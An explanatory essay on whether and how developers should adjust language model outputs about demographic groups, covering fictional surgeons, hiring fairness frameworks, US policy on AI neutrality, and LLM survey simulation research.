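The Pentagon still uses the principles by name. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the Pentagon's head of contracting policy told buyers on 20 October that compliance was mandatory and gave them templates to adapt to the risk of each purchase.

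In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, proposed a policy that would extend the idea beyond government contracts (FTC, 2026). Under the draft, a company that distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological aims may be deceiving its customers. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, errors caused by the technology's limits generally would not raise the same concern, and a prominent disclosure could reduce a company's liability.

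### Data from an unjust society

On the justice view, it matters how the figures came about. If medical schools and hiring committees kept women out of surgery, the 30% figure reflects that exclusion as well as women's own career choices. A model that copies the figure passes the effects of that exclusion on to readers and, in a recruitment tool, to applicants. Every output also depends on someone's choice of training text, tuning examples and sampling settings, so a developer who leaves the result alone has made a choice too and is responsible for it.

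The US government used to lean toward active debiasing. In his order on AI, President Biden warned that AI systems had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities". Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts that position with the government's current one. Many state officials still hold Biden's view. In a reply to the FTC's draft, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) and about twenty other attorneys general argued that developers have always shaped outputs, that no dataset is free of bias, and that responsible companies correct biases to make their products more accurate. They cited a genetics tool that gave less accurate results for non-white patients because its training data, though plentiful, came from a racially homogeneous group.

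That example supports the fidelity view just as well, since better data would improve a prediction that doctors can check. But the attorneys general also argue that adjusting a model to comply with anti-discrimination law never reduces its accuracy. This is right when the adjustment removes an error, but much less clear when the model's prediction was correct and the gap has an earlier cause.

### When equal shares are justified

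Research on fair hiring separates those two cases. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, explain and extend a framework by Friedler and colleagues. An employer wants to know how well each applicant would do the job but sees only CVs, letters and interviews. The choice of a fairness measure depends on how the employer assumes this evidence relates to ability. "What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the evidence reflects ability about equally well for every group. "We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups have the same ability, so any difference in their evidence must be a measurement error.

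Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of each could do the job. The CVs slightly understate every woman's ability, so only 30 women score high enough to be hired. Correcting the women's scores adds the ten whom the employer had wrongly rejected. This makes hiring rates equal and the decisions more accurate.

Now suppose the CVs are right, and 40 of the men but only 30 of the women could do the job. If the employer hires 35 of each, it rejects five men who could do the job and hires five women who couldn't. In Friedler and colleagues' terms, this is unfair because people of similar ability get different results. Equal hiring rates (also called statistical parity or independence) follow from their framework only if the measurement is biased and the groups' actual abilities are equal.

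The framework doesn't cover why only 30 of the women could do the job. Hertweck and colleagues therefore add an earlier stage, the potential people are born with, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Groups with equal potential can reach the job market with different abilities because of their schools, their parents' money and connections, or other people's stereotypes. "We're all equal" can therefore mean equal at birth or equal now. Someone can believe without contradiction that women have the same potential as men and that today's CVs are accurate.

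Hertweck and colleagues give two counterexamples to the rule that hiring rates should be equalised if, and only if, a gap in qualifications comes from injustice or measurement error. The rule can fail in either direction. Suppose unjustly poor schooling has left fewer members of a group able to fly a plane safely. Licensing pilots at equal rates would endanger passengers without improving the schools. Conversely, a city might choose young and old volunteers for a citizens' panel at equal rates, even if the older ones know more about the subject for reasons that involve no injustice. Whether a particular decision should erase an unjust gap therefore also depends on who would be made worse off and whether another remedy would work better.

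Debiasing carries much less risk of harm when the surgeon is fictional, because nobody loses a job over a character's gender and no patient depends on the character's skill. Zheng and colleagues adapt a diagram from Hertweck and colleagues to argue against using labour statistics as the default target for stories. But low risk alone doesn't justify debiasing, so someone who wants half of the surgeons in stories to be women still has to explain why stories should differ from the profession.

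### When treating groups alike is the mistake

Both views can require a model to tell groups apart. In work on "difference awareness", Wang and colleagues distinguish fact-based tests, which have a reasonably objective answer, from value-based tests, whose answers depend on stated values. A third kind, based on associations, specifies neither facts nor values. A typical one compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", without stating whether the answers should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. The dispute over invented surgeons also leaves this unspecified.

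Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier sets of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 were based on treating groups alike. More than half relied on associations. Only three were fully specified and required a model to recognise a difference between groups.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, half of the questions require treating groups differently and half require treating them equally. One question is whether a clothing shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice, so the shop may refuse only the cap. A model that always treated groups alike would get every equal-treatment question right but every question like this one wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore use two scores, one for how many of the real differences a model recognises and one for whether it draws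 distinctions only where it should.

Some of the fact-based questions are about which group was overrepresented in an occupation in 2020. A model that has learned never to distinguish between Black and white workers will get these wrong, which is a failure on both the fidelity view and the justice view.

One of the value-based questions, by contrast, is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit management analysts from a particular group, and people who disagree about affirmative action will disagree about the answer. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the tests whose values suit their purpose instead of averaging over all eight. Even the fact-based tests need updating, since the legal questions reflect US law at the end of 2024.

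### What developers publish

Published rules for a model's behaviour are useful on either view because they let outsiders see what a company has chosen. They also matter legally because the executive order lets vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications or evaluations.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office cites policies from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google that mainly concern dangerous or illegal content. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app, for example, bar outputs that sexually exploit children. These policies show that companies openly override what a model might otherwise produce, but they give no guidance on how many of the surgeons in a model's outputs should be women. Google's explanation of the Gemini episode came closer to offering such guidance because it distinguished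 open requests from specific ones.

The rule would have to be more exact for outsiders to test it. A company might state that when a request leaves a character's gender open and the story is set in the present day, its models' outputs should match the gender split in the latest national labour survey, or be evenly split. Anyone could then check by requesting a thousand stories and counting the characters of each gender.

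### Five questions to ask before correcting a model

Much of the disagreement disappears once a developer looks at a specific task. Five questions help to isolate what remains.

1. Does the task ask for a fact or an invention? A factual question has a right answer, and hopes for a better society can't justify a wrong one. An invention leaves room for choice.

2. Is the reference accurate and current? If a labour survey reached too few members of a group, or a census is six years old, the developer should find better figures before adjusting a model to match them.

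3. Does the gap come from the data or from society? In the surgeon example, the 15 points between the stories (15%) and the profession (30%) come from the text, the training or the sampling. The 20 points between the profession and the population (50%) come from society, though not necessarily all from injustice. Both views support closing the 15-point gap. Closing the 20-point gap requires a further moral argument.

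4. What harm or feedback follows? An applicant whom a tool wrongly rejects loses a job, and the employer never learns how well that person would have done it. A reader of one story loses very little, although many stories together could change what people expect.

5. Can the developer confine the correction and check it? A correction that spills over into historical scenes, or that works in test sentences but not in stories, isn't ready for use, however good its aim.

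The table applies these questions to five tasks.

| Task | Supported by both views | Needs a separate moral argument |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the share of women among surgeons | The latest reliable figure, with its date and country | Very little |
| Inventing a surgeon | Removing errors that come from text, training or sampling | Whether to aim for the profession, the population or something else |
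| Depicting a historical scene | The people who were there | Which part of history to show, if the request leaves that open |
| Screening job applicants | Removing measurement errors | Equalising results when actual qualifications differ |
| Simulating survey respondents | Matching real people's answers, including their variety | Whether to replace real respondents at all |

### Facts and historical scenes

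If a model answers that 20% of surgeons are women because its training data is old, it needs a current source rather than debiasing. An answer of 50% would be false on either view, and it would hide the gap that supporters of the justice view need as evidence.

The reasons for the gap are more contentious. A user who asks why only 30% of surgeons are women wants analysis, and research on discrimination is part of the evidence. The executive order names "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as objectionable concepts, but it also requires truthful analysis that acknowledges uncertainty. A model would violate the truth-seeking principle if it left out well-supported findings about discrimination, or if it presented discrimination as the whole explanation when the evidence is mixed.

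On both views, a picture or story about the US Founding Fathers should not change the men's race. The change is false on the fidelity view, and on the justice view it makes a political order that excluded most people look open to everyone. Wang and colleagues similarly criticise approaches that ignore race for also ignoring past discrimination. They also mention a case that did not involve drawing a historical figure, in which Gemini suggested the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China.

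Old text is useful here because a story set in a hospital in 1955 should resemble 1955, but it isn't always reliable. If newspapers of the time seldom mentioned the hospital's cleaners or Black nurses, a model trained on them may leave those workers out. Staff records or later historical research would be a better guide to who worked there. Adding the missing workers would make the story more accurate, but adding a female chief surgeon the hospital never had would not. A user who wants a recast version can ask for one, and the order's neutrality principle allows judgments the user requests.

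### The invented surgeon

A developer can raise women's share of the surgeons from 15% to 30% without settling the dispute. Many current models, however, overrepresent women. In Zheng and colleagues' test, women's share of the American chief executive characters was far above their share of both the profession and the population. Both sides therefore have reason to want it lower, and they disagree only about where between those two shares it should end up.

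The evidence on harm doesn't clearly favour either end of that range. If stories influenced readers in the same proportion as image results did in Kay and colleagues' experiment, raising the share of women among fictional surgeons from 30% to 50% would raise readers' estimates of women's real share by only about 1.4 percentage points. That is too little to show that a target of 50% seriously misleads readers, or that one of 30% does much to keep women out of surgery. Years of exposure could have a larger effect.

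The choice depends mostly on what the stories are for. A publisher of children's books may want girls to imagine themselves as surgeons as easily as boys do, which is a good reason to aim for 50%. A careers service that generates typical working days has a better reason to aim for 30%. A general chatbot usually isn't told the user's purpose. Its developer could defend either target, but should publish the choice and let users change it. Publishing the choice probably also qualifies it for the order's exception for judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user".

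The remaining difficulty is technical, since Jiang and colleagues' tuning corrected short answers but not stories. Software that picks a character's gender at random when the request leaves it open would be easier to limit to those requests, and easier to check, than tuning.

### Job applicants

Wrong decisions do the most harm in screening, and a rule made for fiction fits worst there. A developer who tunes a model to write about more women should check that it doesn't also start to favour women when ranking CVs. GPT-4o-mini has already favoured women in tests on job decisions.

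US guidelines from 1978 gave employers a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. If one group's hiring rate is less than four-fifths of another's, the employer may be liable. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, hiring 40 men and 30 women gives a ratio of 0.75, which fails the test whether the CVs understate women's ability or report it correctly. Failing is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the rule is a poor way to decide what to do. Hertweck and colleagues cite research showing that vendors of hiring software nevertheless treat it as a hard limit.

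If the investigation finds that the CVs are misleading, both views support a correction. The employer should fix the measurement for everyone, for example by no longer deducting points for career breaks that are irrelevant to the work. Setting a lower cutoff for women could be illegal, because US law has barred employers since 1991 from using different cutoff scores for men and women on employment tests.

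In some cases, the argument for debiasing doesn't depend on a theory of equal shares. The attorneys general cite iTutorGroup, which agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle a government lawsuit over software that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age. The software rejected people regardless of whether they could do the job, which is inaccurate as well as unjust.

If the CVs are accurate, and unequal schooling explains why fewer women qualify, the employer faces the problem that Hertweck and colleagues describe. Hiring 35 of each would give five women jobs that would otherwise go to five better-qualified men, though neither group caused the inequality. Paid training or wider recruitment might help women more and harm others less, but it would take longer, and people who agree on all the figures can still disagree about which option is better.

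The lack of records about rejected applicants strengthens the case for intervening, and trying out some applicants near the cutoff would supply the missing evidence. Applicant screening is also easier to check than model-written fiction, because an employer can compare hiring rates every month and follow up on the people it hired. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require the data for such screening systems to be examined for bias.

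### Simulated survey respondents

Pollsters and companies use language models to imitate survey respondents, for instance to try out a questionnaire before paying for a real survey. The respondents are invented, but as a group they have to answer as the real population would. A simulation that made people less prejudiced or better informed than they are would be useless for this purpose, so neither view supports such changes.

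A simulation can have the correct share of each group and still be unrealistic. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real participants in three US surveys, then had the models answer the same questions. The simulated participants' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as the real participants' opinions. Party membership also explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The newest commercial model in the comparison, GPT-6.1-Sol, exaggerated these patterns most.

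In effect, the models portrayed party members as stereotypes. A campaign that relied on such a simulation would greatly overestimate how far apart Democrats and Republicans are, and would miss the many voters who agree with their party on only some issues.

Bang and colleagues then adjusted the answers so that the overall result for each question matched the real survey. On one survey, this reduced the excess correlation only from 1.73 to 1.54 times the human level for a Qwen model, and from 2.80 to 2.43 for a Gemma model. A developer who checked only the overall results would have missed the remaining excess correlation.

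Higher temperatures, invented life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes are common ways of adding variety. They weakened the correlations, but mainly by making each simulated person answer more randomly. Real people mostly give the same answer when asked again ten days later. With these remedies, the Qwen model's simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real ones.

Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each simulated person stable differences, such as low interest in politics, strong attachment to tradition, or views on taxes that depart from the party line. They also adjusted the answers to match published totals for each party. With Qwen, the simulated people were then 95% as consistent as real people, and their opinions on unrelated issues were only 1.10 times as strongly correlated as real people's, close to the ratio of 1.06 between two samples of real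 people. The commercial model improved only partially.

This is active debiasing in the sense that it deliberately changes what a model says about groups. People on both sides of the dispute can support it because the result can be checked against a real survey. Such a survey may not exist for a small or neglected group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that models asked to speak for people with impaired vision often sounded more like outsiders imitating them than like members of the group. A better simulation might reduce the error, but blind people could still reasonably object if a council consulted a model about street crossings instead of asking them.
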